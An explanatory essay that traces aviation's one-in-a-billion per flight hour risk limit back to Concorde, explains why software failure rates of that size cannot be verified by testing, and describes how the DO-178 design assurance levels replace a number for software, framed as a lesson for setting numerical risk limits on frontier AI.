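# Numerical risk limits for frontier AI and the lesson of aviation software

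## What is a numerical risk tolerance, and where did one in a billion come from?

A numerical risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a regulator or developer will accept, expressed as a number that reflects the likelihood and severity of harm. A risk threshold is a stated limit on estimated risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm. Civil aviation has used such limits since the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The best known limits the probability of a failure that would destroy an aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Some researchers and policy bodies now want regulators to set comparable limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

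Aviation regulators put probabilities on the failure of pumps, valves and circuits, but not of software, because nobody could verify them. For software, they instead asked for more rigorous development wherever a failure would do more harm. Anyone who proposes a number for AI therefore faces the same question aviation did, which is whether a regulator may demand a probability that no one can check. Part of the answer lies in the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure, which came from round numbers and one openly arbitrary assumption.

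### Severity classes and allowed probabilities

Aviation's scheme grades failure conditions by how badly they affect the aircraft and people. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake by a pilot, a mechanic or the people who wrote the requirements or built the design. An error can cause a failure, but the FAA doesn't count it as one.

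Safety engineers make a related distinction between random and systematic failures. A random failure, such as a perished hydraulic seal, comes from wear or physical chance, and engineers can estimate its rate from data on similar parts. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in requirements, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, if a landing-gear program mishandles a particular combination of sensor readings, every aircraft carrying that program will fail in the same way when it meets that combination.

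The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, gives the allowed probabilities for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way of complying with a rule and has no legal force. The rule in this case is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards. Its central requirement, which contains no figures, is that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure.

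| Failure condition | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Allowed probability, in words | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety or operation | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of function or safety margin | Discomfort for passengers; slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10^-3 or less, above 10^-5 |
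| Major | Significant loss of function or safety margin | Distress, possibly injuries; significantly more work for the crew | Remote | Order of 10^-5 or less, above 10^-7 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of function or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew; a crew too burdened to rely on | Extremely remote | Order of 10^-7 or less, above 10^-9 |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | Extremely improbable | Order of 10^-9 or less |

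The allowed probability falls by a factor of about a hundred with each step in severity from minor to catastrophic. A result below the stated range also complies, and the FAA does not ask manufacturers for a calculation for minor failure conditions.

The average probability per flight hour is the number of times analysts expect a failure condition to occur over the entire life of every aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, analysts usually divide the probability for one typical flight by the length of that flight. An extremely improbable failure condition is defined as one that nobody expects to see during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A rough calculation shows that this definition is consistent with the figure of 10^-9 per hour. If a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 75 million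 hours in total. Over those hours, a failure condition with a probability of 10^-9 per hour would be expected to occur 0.075 times, which means it has roughly a 7 percent chance of ever happening on that type.

### How Concorde's certifiers arrived at 10^-9

In an appendix to the circular, the FAA traces the figure to the British Civil Aviation Authority and its work on Concorde. The British authority took the probability of a severe accident, from any cause, to be on the order of one per million flight hours. For a sense of scale, the International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a life of 100 years lasts about 876,000 hours, so the rate is close to one accident in a very long lifetime spent entirely in the air. The authority then estimated, roughly, that a tenth of severe accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. It reasoned that systems on the new aircraft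 should do better than that share:

10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 severe accidents from systems per flight hour.

This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions combined. The Concorde standard set numerical limits for the less severe classes of failure condition but not for individual catastrophic ones, because its fail-safe philosophy did not allow any single failure, however unlikely, to cause a catastrophe.

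The combined limit turned out to be awkward to apply. To show that an aircraft met it, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, a task that the FAA's account describes as onerous and somewhat impractical. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a European body that worked with the FAA on common requirements, gave the same reason in their own guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*: nobody could say whether a design had met the target until someone had analysed all its systems together in numbers. So the British authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions in its systems, and gave each an equal share:

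10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition.

The one-in-a-billion limit is thus a workaround for a target that was too hard to check. It let a manufacturer analyse one failure condition at a time and stop once each met the limit.

Very little of this derivation is based on measurement. The accident rate of 10^-6 is the best supported figure, though only as an order of magnitude. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier edition of the circular, describes the numerical criteria as based on historical data about accidents and hazardous incidents. The one-tenth share for systems is a rough estimate from the same kind of record. Requiring new designs to do no worse than this share is a reasonable policy judgement. The count of 100 conditions is not based on data, and the European guidance describes it as "assumed, arbitrarily". The equal split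 of risk among those conditions is not based on data either.

The arithmetic holds whether or not the failures are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. With 100 conditions at 10^-9 per hour each, the total stays within 10^-7. But the total rises with the number of conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, could reach 10^-6 per hour from its systems alone, which is the whole accident rate that the British authority started from. Even with 100 conditions, if every one were at its limit, about 7.5 catastrophes would be expected in the 75 million hours flown by the imaginary fleet above, although each condition on its own would be "not anticipated to occur".

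The FAA adopted the British approach in *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first edition of the circular. Until 1970 the agency had mainly asked whether an aircraft could survive a single fault. It then changed its rules to cover combinations of faults, since systems had become more complex and more flights depended on them. By 1982 its engineers found some designs hard to judge from conventional analysis, tests and past experience, so they used probabilities as a further tool. The first edition had only three classes. American guidance did not include a separate hazardous class until 2024, but the 10^-9 at the top of the scale has not changed.

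### How a manufacturer shows that a design meets it

No one observes a rate of 10^-9 directly, since a single unit would have to run for more than 100,000 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from more common events that they have records of. They start with a failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of part failures that would cause it. They take each part's failure rate from service experience or an industry standard, then combine the rates.

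The combining step is what makes very small numbers attainable. If two failures are independent, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The FAA gives an example with a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it occurs. Suppose the probability that a backup has already failed unnoticed is 1 in 1,000. If the one further failure needed for a catastrophe has a rate of 10^-6 per flight hour, the combined rate is 10^-9. If that further failure is ten times as frequent, at 10^-5, the manufacturer has to check the backup often enough to hold the chance of a hidden failure to 1 in 10,000. An airline fleet can supply real evidence about rates of 10^-5 or 10^-6, and the remaining factor of a thousand or more comes from multiplying by the probability of the hidden failure.

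Such analyses tend to go wrong at the multiplication step. The FAA reported in its 1982 circular that the problem it saw most often in manufacturers' calculations was the treatment of events that were not independent. An analyst might enter one failure at two places in the fault tree and multiply its probability by itself, or overlook that two apparently separate systems used the same electrical supply. Either mistake can make a one-in-a-thousand event look like a one-in-a-million event. To address this, the modern circular counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

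### The FAA's limits on its own number

The figures in the table, including 10^-9, apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, which in practice means contributors with a failure rate that someone can estimate and manage. They are guidelines for use within the circular's method of analysis rather than pass marks, and the FAA states that they are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

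The FAA generally does not accept calculation alone as proof that a failure condition is extremely improbable. It also wants engineering judgement, because the inputs vary and the analysis is uncertain. If experience indicates that the condition can occur, a calculated probability of 10^-9 will not be enough. The FAA acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, which is why the table includes the phrase "on the order of". For the two rarest classes, a result up to three times the stated figure can still pass, and the FAA may accept a larger factor case by case.

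The FAA is least willing to rely on probability when it assesses single failures. A manufacturer must assume that any one element can fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and must show that the aircraft would survive. One of the few narrow exceptions covers a failure so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss it outright, and the FAA forbids manufacturers from using probabilistic methods to make that case. In 1988 the FAA had said even more bluntly that service experience in which a failure has never occurred, however extensive, can never be enough.

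When the FAA revised its rules in 2024, it added a requirement that designers account for how system failures affect the aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing took the opposite view. The final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), rejected the exclusion because the FAA held that single failures should be assumed regardless of probability and that leaving them out would reduce safety.

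In some areas the FAA does not require a probability. It does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, so it examines whether the crew would notice a problem and could reasonably deal with it. It also exempts certain emergency exits, escape aids and emergency lighting from the probability requirements, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine how likely a given scenario is. For that equipment it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. It is therefore ordinary practice in aviation not to set a number when nobody can support one, and software is the largest example.

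The FAA has kept the Concorde values for half a century, arguing that aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole approach of fail-safe design, judgement and calculation, but weaker evidence for 10^-9 in particular, since nobody has used the same approach with a different number, or without one, for comparison.

### Where the number runs out

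The calculation above starts from a failure rate for a part, and software has no such rate. A program does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, a conventional flight-control program will do the same thing on its last day in service as on its first, and if it fails, the cause was there from the beginning. Engineers can use records of worn bearings to forecast failures in the next bearing of the same make. They can't do this for a newly written program, because its mistakes are specific to it and no population of similar parts exists.

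Redundancy also helps less with software than with hardware. Engineers may multiply the failure probabilities of two pumps because the pumps seldom fail in the same minute by chance, but two computers running identical code will make the same mistake on the same input. The FAA lists errors in requirements, design and implementation among the possible common causes of failure, so under its definition a fault shared by both computers is one failure. Engineers therefore can't multiply two small probabilities to reach 10^-9, as they could for hardware.

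In the 1982 circular that adopted the numbers, the FAA noted growing concern about software errors in digital avionics and reported that neither it nor the industry had identified a valid quantitative method for evaluating their probability. Six years later, it explained that its methods did not apply directly to software because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remain after development and testing. The rule still requires a catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, even when software causes it. For the software's contribution, the FAA referred manufacturers to DO-178, a separate industry standard that sets requirements for how they develop and check the code.

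## Why could a one-in-a-billion software failure rate not be verified?

The direct way to find a new program's failure rate is to run it and count the failures. This works for modest rates. But testing for a rate of 10^-9 per hour, the limit aviation inherited from Concorde, would take hundreds of thousands of years. The known shortcuts either take almost as long or depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

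### The length of a clean test

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of getting through one hour without failing is about 1 − r. Its chance of getting through T hours is that number multiplied by itself T times, which for small r comes very close to an exponential:

P(no failures in T hours) = (1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT).

A regulator might ask for 99 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than 10^-9. In statistical terms, a program with a worse rate must then have less than a 1 percent chance of passing the test. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.01 and r to 10^-9 gives the length of the test:

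T = ln(100) ÷ 10^-9 ≈ 4.6 × 10^9 hours.

Showing with 99 percent confidence that software fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a single failure, or about 525,000 years. Even 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the general rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. Supporting a failure probability of 10^-x per hour takes 3 × 10^x failure-free hours for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99 percent.

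Running many copies at once shortens the wait. A thousand copies would need about 525 years, and a million copies about six months. But each copy of a flight-control program needs its own computers and a realistic simulation of the aircraft. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested. They considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about 10^-10 per hour. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and the first failure among 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years.

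Airlines do run many copies, but only after the regulator has approved the aircraft. The imaginary fleet of the previous section accumulates 75 million hours over 25 years. Reaching 4.6 billion hours would take about 61 such fleets, all flying for 25 years without a software failure. If one fleet had a perfect record by the time its aircraft were due for retirement, we could conclude with 99 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 6 × 10^-8 per hour, which is sixty times the limit.

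A tester can also try to run the program faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is no idle time to skip. The tester must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

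### Why a repair restarts the count

The 4.6 billion hours must all come from the same program, running without failure. If the program failed once and the tester left it unchanged, a total of about 6.6 billion hours with no second failure would give the same 99 percent confidence. But nobody would knowingly leave a fault in software that can bring down an aircraft. Repairing the fault changes the program, so the earlier hours no longer count toward the total.

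The hours a program ran before a repair cannot safely be counted as evidence for the repaired version, even at a small discount and even if the two versions are nearly the same. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability at City University in London, explains that a repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how serious that fault may be. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free hours since the last fix. Any other change to the code raises the same problem unless someone can show that the old evidence still applies.

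*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One never failed. The other failed ten times, and its programmers fixed the cause each time. Neither program now has a known defect, but only the first program's record gives much reason to expect another 10,000 hours without failure. The second program probably has other defects that haven't been found.

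A change in the program's surroundings can invalidate the hours too. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of hours run with the signals present could have shown how it would behave without them.

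### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini put the same difficulty more intuitively in 1993. They concluded that someone who knew little about a program beforehand and then watched it run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another t hours without a failure.

The result takes a few lines to derive. To represent ignorance, treat every failure rate r as equally plausible before the test. A program with rate r has a chance e^(−rt) of surviving the test, so after t clean hours each rate keeps a weight in proportion to e^(−rt). High rates lose nearly all their weight, because a program that fails often would probably have failed by then. The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−rs) under these weights, taken over all rates from zero upwards:

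P(survive s more hours) = ∫ e^(−r(t+s)) dr ÷ ∫ e^(−rt) dr = t ÷ (t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without failure. It has about one chance in 100,000 of completing the next billion. To reduce the chance of failure in the next hour to 10^-9, the tester needs about a billion hours without failure. To be 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 10^-9, the tester needs 4.6 billion, as before.

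The starting assumption is open to question. An assessor who already has good reason to trust a program can draw a much stronger conclusion from the same test. But most of that confidence would come from the prior belief, which someone would have to justify to a regulator. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better statistics to remove the problem. They thought a team that had achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. A program may well be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate in advance.

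### Extrapolating from the repairs

If testing the finished program takes too long, its debugging history might help engineers estimate its failure rate. They record how long the program runs between failures as programmers find and remove its faults. They then fit a statistical model, called a reliability growth model, to these times and use it to calculate the failure rate of the latest version.

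Butler and Finelli fitted curves to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 0.98 at the first stage of debugging to less than 0.001 at the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. For a system with ten inputs a second, their requirement of 10^-9 over ten hours comes to about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the twenty-third fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, or once in 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time needed to find the last fault that had to be repaired ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years.

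These figures assume that the curve holds perfectly across many orders of magnitude where nobody has data. Even if it does, the method saves little testing time, because programmers can't repair a fault until they have seen it, and the remaining faults are the rare ones. Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. He also cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in about 5,000 years of running.

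### Writing the program several times

Copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, but programs written separately might fail independently. Engineers could then multiply their failure probabilities, as they do for hardware. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions from one specification, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two of them fail on the same input.

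If each of the three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on 10^-12 of inputs. There are three pairs, so the system fails on about 3 × 10^-12 of inputs. At one input per second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about 10^-8 for an hour. A tester could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and calculate the system's rate from those results. Without independence, however, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 10^-2 for the hour, so almost all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

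John Knight and Nancy Leveson put the assumption to the test in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli report, a version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average. There are 351 ways to choose a pair from 27 versions, so independence would predict at most about

351 × 0.0007² × 1,000,000 ≈ 170

inputs on which two or more versions failed together. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. They rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and later experiments by other researchers agreed.

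Programmers who work apart can still make similar mistakes, which explains part of the excess. Littlewood points to the subtler effect of some inputs being harder to handle correctly than others, which would operate even if the teams had nothing in common. If two versions never fail on 99 percent of inputs, but each has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the remaining 1 percent, each fails on one input in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure probability of one in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, because both versions can fail only on the same hard inputs.

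Several versions may still be better than one. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which found that a majority vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to nine over a single version. That gain is useful but far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently, and an engineer can't know the gain for a new system without measuring how often its versions fail together.

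Testing whether versions of a program fail independently would also take too long. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a given pair would fail together about once in 10^10 hours. If they instead failed together once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can therefore reveal dependence between unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot establish independence between programs reliable enough for an airliner.

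Proof offers a different kind of escape, since a program proved correct needs no failure rate. In formal verification, engineers use mathematics to show that the code does what its specification requires. Littlewood raises two objections: the proof may contain an error, and the specification may be wrong. He does see a use for proof when a complex system has a much simpler backup. Suppose tests show that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and experts put the chance that the backup contains any fault at all at 1 percent. Even if a faulty backup always failed together with the main system, the combined probability would be

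10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6 per demand,

provided that whether the backup has a fault is independent of whether the main system fails. This is easier to believe than independence between the failures of two complex programs. It suits a reactor, where the backup only has to shut the plant down, better than an aircraft that has to keep flying. The 1 percent is also still an expert's judgement.

### Does software have a failure rate at all?

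All the calculations so far treat a program's failures as chance events, and some engineers reject this outright. Daniels and Tudor, who work in British software-safety firms, argue that most statistical models of software wrongly treat its execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success each time, like coin tosses. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success stays the same.

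One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit counter. The program works correctly 65,535 times, the highest number the counter can hold, and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. A tester who stopped just before that run would have seen no failures and no sign that one was coming. Another program mishandles 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it will run without fault for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

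Ladkin and Littlewood had set out the opposing view in the paper that Daniels and Tudor attacked. They agree that software failures are systematic, but argue that nobody can predict when an input that triggers one will arrive. On this account, a program's failure probability is the combined probability of all the inputs it handles wrongly. If landing-gear software mishandles exactly one combination of sensor readings, and that combination occurs on one landing in a million, the failure probability is one in a million per landing. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, likewise distinguish between deterministic and predictable software.

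Part of the disagreement is about the word "reliability". In a mailing-list exchange, Tudor accepted that a program's environment is almost certainly random, but he insisted that the program itself is not and so has no reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, proposed speaking instead of the reliability of a program and its environment as a pair. A regulator needs to know the reliability of the pair, because passengers' safety depends on how the program behaves in its environment.

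The rest of the disagreement is about how often real software meets the assumptions. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor had never defined a trial. A proper trial begins from a known state, usually with the memory cleared, and ends in success or failure. If a counter carries over from one run to the next, the runs are not independent, and the analyst should not use the model. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-day case a textbook mistake because the tester did not sample the dates on which people would use the program. They added that statisticians have long had methods for programs with memory and for failure probabilities that change.

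These replies defend the mathematics, but they also show how much an assessor must know before using it. The tester has to know that the date matters, or that a counter is approaching its limit, and a record without failures can hide a dependency the tester overlooked. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves warn against simply plugging in the numbers. They consider an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs. The only plausible way to define a single trial is as everything that happens between starting the system and shutting it down, and such a long sequence of inputs is very unlikely to occur twice. They don't see how anyone could show that future use would match past use closely enough for those hours to count as evidence of reliability.

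For systems that act rarely and then reset, Littlewood and Strigini have the better case. A reactor's protection system may face a real demand only once a year, but a tester can present it with thousands of simulated ones, each starting from the same state. If the system handles about 4,600 of these without failing, the tests support a one-in-1,000 probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when called on to act. Daniels and Tudor also accept that the assumptions may hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

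Testing cannot practically verify a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour. Even if the test's assumptions hold, it needs 4.6 billion hours without a failure, and a test that long may still not reveal a hidden counter or a date fault. Daniels and Tudor agree that the hours required would be very large even on their opponents' assumptions, and Littlewood and Strigini agree that no one can demonstrate the highest levels of reliability in advance. A regulator can therefore decline to set a numerical failure rate for flight software without deciding whether software really has one.

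### A number without support: the Therac-25

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Regulators could relax the requirement to a rate that tests can verify, or they could stop trying to verify the required rate by experiment. A decade earlier, the maker of a medical device had done neither and had simply written down very small probabilities.

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner examined the company's 1983 safety analysis in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The company's analysts drew a fault tree, as aviation engineers do, and entered a probability of 10^-11 that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10^-9 that it would select the wrong mode. They justified neither figure, and they excluded remaining programming errors from the analysis, assuming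 that extensive testing had already reduced them.

Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Leveson and Turner traced some of the overdoses to mistakes in the software. One mistake involved a counter much like Daniels and Tudor's, but smaller. It returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and on those passes the program skipped a safety check.

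## What do design assurance levels require instead of a probability?

The Therac-25's analysts put a probability of software failure into their fault tree without evidence for it. Civil aviation leaves that probability out and instead requires manufacturers to show that they developed and checked the software with a rigour that matches the harm it could do. The grades of rigour, called design assurance levels or software levels, run from A, the strictest, to E.

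### The attempt to set a number

The five levels date from *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), better known as DO-178B. RTCA, an association of American aeronautical organisations from government and industry, wrote it jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart. RTCA can only make recommendations, but the FAA accepts compliance with DO-178 as one way to get software approved.

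The first edition, in 1982, prescribed a set of processes centred on documentation and testing. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools for avionics software, the 1985 revision suggested varying the amount of work with how critical the software was, but remained prescriptive. DO-178B was a complete rewrite.

While preparing DO-178B, the committee examined methods for estimating the probability that errors remain in software after verification, hoping to turn these estimates into numerical requirements. It concluded that the available methods did not give results anyone could trust to the degree required, so the document offers no guidance on software error rates. The industry gave up on writing a numerical limit for software because it found no way to check compliance, rather than withdrawing a limit that manufacturers had been meeting.

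DO-178B lists statistical models of software reliability among its alternative methods, alongside formal methods and product service history, and a manufacturer who wants credit for one has to justify it to the regulator. The current edition, DO-178C (2011), still has a section on reliability models, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers. Both editions also state that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, so an analyst can't enter 10^-9 in a fault tree just because the software is level A.

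### From a hazard to a level

Suppose a computer on a new airliner moves the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. Early in the design, the manufacturer's engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed, without yet analysing how the computer will perform it. They consider the loss of elevator control and the possibility that the computer moves the elevators wrongly or when it should not move them at all. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, notes that such malfunctions are often more serious than a loss of function. His 2011 paper, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes the process that follows.

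If a wrong elevator command could bring down the aircraft, engineers classify the failure condition as catastrophic. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, so the manufacturer calculates how often the computer's circuits, the actuators and the power supplies will fail. The software that produces the command must also meet level A. The severity class determines both the probability limit and the software level, and neither is derived from the other.

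| Level | Worst failure condition the software could cause | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the manufacturer has to achieve, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements. Independent checking means someone other than the person who did the work verifies it. DO-178C changed the number of objectives slightly, to 71 for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D.

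The assurance requirements depend on the severity class, which is a matter of judgement. The FAA lets engineers base it on service experience, operational judgement and a systematic examination of each function. They must also consider whether several functions could fail together, since the combined effect may be worse than any single loss. If they wrongly conclude that a fault in the elevator software would have only minor effects, the software will have to meet 28 objectives instead of 66, and dangerous errors will be more likely to remain in it.

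In *Explicate ’78* (2018), NASA researchers C. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon reconstructed the reasoning of DO-178C for the FAA, working through the levels from the bottom up. At level D, the manufacturer has to show that the software's high-level requirements follow from those of the surrounding system, and that the finished program meets them, even when it receives abnormal inputs. Level C adds checks on the design, the source code and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. Level B mostly adds independence, along with stricter testing. Level A differs from level B only in how much confidence the checks should provide, and adds no new property that the software must have.

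### Evidence and review

The manufacturer first plans how it will meet the objectives and asks the regulator to agree to the plan. DO-178C describes suitable activities for each objective, but Holloway and Graydon point out that these are only suggestions. With the regulator's approval, a manufacturer may meet an objective in another way.

For the elevator software, the evidence would include requirements, test procedures, test results and reports of every problem found. The manufacturer also has to record which version of each file it tested and which it installs, so that an assessor can see which version the evidence concerns.

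Company engineers approved by the FAA do much of the review. They follow the project and hold formal reviews at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse. The defence is that these engineers know the system better than an outsider would, and that the FAA could not otherwise put as many people on the work.

The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not the elevator software on its own, because many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact unexpectedly.

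### Tracing code to requirements

Suppose the elevators could overstress the tail if they moved too far at high speed. A system requirement might then limit their movement. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, such as "when airspeed is above 300 knots, the computer must never command more than five degrees of elevator movement." A low-level requirement specifies where the program gets the airspeed, which units it uses and how it rounds the result. A programmer writes a few lines of code from this, and a tester writes tests for them.

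At each step, engineers record a link between the new item and the one it came from. A reviewer can follow these links down to find requirements that no code carries out or no test covers, and up to find code that serves no requirement. Such code is a safety concern because it might do something in flight that the hazard assessment did not cover. At level A, engineers also trace the machine instructions that the compiler generates, since a compiler can add instructions with no counterpart in the source code.

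Programmers sometimes have to write a requirement that doesn't come from any system requirement, such as what the computer should do when two airspeed sensors disagree. Engineers call this a derived requirement. They have to pass it back to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

Tracing can show that the program limits the elevators to five degrees because a requirement specified it, but not that five degrees was the right limit. If the tail can withstand only three degrees, the aircraft will be unsafe even if every step traces correctly.

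### Structural coverage at level A

A program can pass all its tests even if some of its code never ran. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. Level C requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Level B also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

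Suppose the same computer extends the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing. It should do so if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. This decision contains three conditions, and four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | Spoilers armed | Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
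| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, and their outcomes differ, which shows that this condition affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels.

If the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", the spoilers would extend only when both sets of wheels were down. A tester could meet the level B criterion with one test in which every condition is true and another in which the spoilers are not armed. The faulty program would pass both. It would fail test 1, because it would keep the spoilers retracted when only the left wheels had touched down.

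MC/DC also keeps the number of tests manageable. A decision with n separate conditions has 2^n combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Tests can cover all of the code and still miss something the programmer left out. If the programmer had forgotten the right wheels, the code would contain only two conditions, and three tests could cover it fully without checking the right wheels properly. DO-178 therefore requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests cover. Rushby identifies two further benefits of this rule. It pushes engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from vague ones would be unlikely to reach every branch of the code. It can also expose unneeded code, since code that the tests never reach may serve no requirement.

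Full MC/DC covers the conditions in each decision but not every sequence of inputs over time. A test suite could satisfy it and still end long before the 16-bit counter from the previous section returned to zero.

### How levels and numbers coexist

For simple systems, manufacturers could traditionally find design errors by testing every case. The FAA says such testing may be impossible for complex, integrated systems because nobody can determine all the states they might enter, or impractical because there are too many states to test. It therefore accepts development assurance for those systems, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

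A safety assessment thus contains two kinds of evidence. Suppose the elevators have two separate computers, each with a hardware failure rate of 10^-5 per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10,

which is comfortably within the limit. But if both computers run the same program, one mistake in it could disable both at once. Level A addresses that possibility without giving it a number. The calculated 10^-10 therefore describes the hardware on the assumption that the software works. If the shared program actually failed once in 10^7 hours, software would dominate the total, and the true rate would be about a hundred times the 10^-9 limit.

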